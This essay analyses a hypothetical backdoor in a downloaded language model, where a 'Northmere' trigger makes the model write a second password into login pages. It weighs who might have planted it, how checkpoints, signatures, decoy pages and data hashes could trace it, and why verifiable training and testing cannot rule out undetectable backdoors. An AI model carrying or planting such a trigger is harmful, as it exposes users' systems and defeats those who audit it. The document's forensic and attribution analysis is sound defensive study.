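Suppose auditors show that a downloaded Chinese model writes the second password into Northmere's login pages, and other researchers reproduce the result. This would be the first confirmed backdoor in a major model's weights, and many people would immediately blame the Chinese government. Matsuoka does not count a developer's nationality as evidence of a backdoor. He points out that many people can alter a model or its training data, including anyone who fine-tunes it, merges it with another model, rounds its weights or breaks into the service that distributes it. On his scale of evidence, harmful behaviour in an official release does not by itself show that anyone intended it.

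| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Why that evidence might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Many similar names produce similar flaws | An attacker may have trained a broad trigger to look like a mistake |
| Poisoned web data | The planted text is on public websites, and other developers' models react to it | The developer may have put the text there itself |
| Rogue employee | One person's account added the examples without approval | Someone may have stolen the account |
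| Later tamperer | The developer's original file behaves normally | The developer may have replaced the original after the discovery |
| The company | Managers approved the examples or tested the trigger | They may have thought it was a security experiment |
| A state | Orders, payments, or an agency that used the password | An agency may have found the backdoor without planting it |

If only Northmere's name triggers the behavior and the second password is always the same, an accident is very unlikely. However, such a specific trigger identifies the target but not the attacker, because a rival who wanted to discredit the developer might choose the same target as a spy would.

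Training records could help narrow down when and where the trigger was added. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, and investigators could test each copy for the trigger. If it worked in the copy from 14 May but not in the one from 7 May, they would look at what data the model received that week and who had added it. They could also search the whole training set for "Northmere". They would suspect an outsider if the examples were in pages collected from the web, and someone with access to the company's systems if they were in an internal file.

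A signed release helps investigators tell whether a backdoor came from the developer or from someone who altered the model later. If the signed file contains the backdoor, either someone added it before the developer signed the file or someone stole the signing key. If only a smaller, repackaged version contains it, suspicion falls on whoever made that version. A signature also stops the developer from quietly replacing the file and claiming the original was clean, provided other people kept copies.

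If a backdoor sends data out, investigators can trace the server that receives it and find out who rented it and who collected the data. The Northmere backdoor sends nothing, but investigators could set up a decoy login page with the second password and record who uses it. Either method could catch someone who exploits the backdoor, but that person may not have planted it, as Matsuoka notes of triggers in general. An attacker can also rent a server under a false name or use someone else's.

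Investigators would probably need documents or witnesses to establish that a state ordered the backdoor, as they did with Crypto AG and Dual EC. An employee's confession might not settle the question, because someone who acted without the company's knowledge could still have been working for an intelligence agency. Another country's agency could recruit someone at a Chinese developer to gain access to the users of a popular model, and a Chinese agency could do the same at an American company.

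### Verifiable training

Investigators would have better records if developers could prove how they had trained their models. In one type of scheme, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data, settings and random numbers used in each one. A checker then picks some of the intervals, repeats the training for them and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

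Repeating parts of a training run can show that the published model came from the recorded process, but it is expensive. If a training run cost $50 million, repeating 1 per cent of it would cost about $500,000. Saving a model with a trillion weights 1,000 times, at two bytes per weight, would take 2 million gigabytes of storage. A partial check can also miss tampering. If the developer had secretly altered the weights in one of the 1,000 intervals between saves, a checker who repeated ten at random would have a 1 per cent chance of picking the altered one. Computer chips also vary slightly in how they round numbers, so the checker has to accept small mismatches, and a careful developer might hide a change among them.

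A developer could provide a cryptographic proof that it carried out each training step correctly, which a checker could verify quickly without repeating the training. But producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022. The checker must also make sure that nobody tampered with the random numbers used in training, since in their white-box construction the trainer tampers only with those numbers and otherwise follows the prescribed procedure exactly. They suggest that the checker could supply the numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together.

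The greater difficulty is that these proofs suit a customer who chooses the data and training method and only rents the computers. DeepSeek and OpenAI make those choices themselves. A perfect proof would show that a model came from a particular set of data, but that set could still contain 250 poisoned documents. Anyone who repeated the training would reproduce the backdoor those documents create.

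Training records would still be valuable once someone had found a trigger. If the developer had published a hash of its training data when it released the model, it could not later delete the Northmere examples and give investigators the rest as if it were the full set. Investigators could check the data against the hash in private, so the developer would not have to publish data it may want to keep secret for commercial or copyright reasons. This check would help most in deciding whether the trigger came from poisoned web pages or an insider, but it would not reveal an order from a government.

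### Whether an untestable claim is empty

If a critic says that a model has a backdoor and explains every clean test by saying the backdoor is well hidden, no test result could count against the claim. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. By this standard, the critic's claim is not scientific, and a developer can fairly complain that it cannot refute the accusation.

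The complaint is justified when the critic presents the claim as a finding. But a statement can be true and important even if testing cannot refute it. "This model has some trigger" is hard to refute because there are so many possible triggers, but a single working one would confirm it, and leaked records could too. The claim that Crypto AG had rigged its machines turned out to be true, although an earlier examination had been inconclusive.

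A possibility that cannot be tested can also affect a decision. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) conclude that anyone who uses a model from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. People often have to act on risks they cannot rule out, but they still need some idea of how likely those risks are. The proofs of undetectability do not establish how likely a backdoor is.

Suppose an agency puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 per cent, made up of 0.8 per cent for a simple one and 0.2 per cent for one that no test can find. If a test that catches 90 per cent of simple backdoors finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls to about 0.28 per cent. Further tests could bring it close to 0.2 per cent but no lower, because that figure is the agency's original guess about the undetectable kind, which testing cannot check.

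The critic should therefore explain where that guess comes from. It could rest on the developer's past conduct, the state's power over the company, or the value of the target, all of which other people can debate. The critic could also name evidence that would lower the estimate, such as an independent inspection of the training data. If no evidence would change the critic's mind, the claim gives a buyer no reason to prefer one supplier to another, because it applies equally to every model the buyer did not train. A buyer who rejected Chinese open-weight models only because no test can rule out hidden access would also have to reject closed American models, which outsiders can examine even less.
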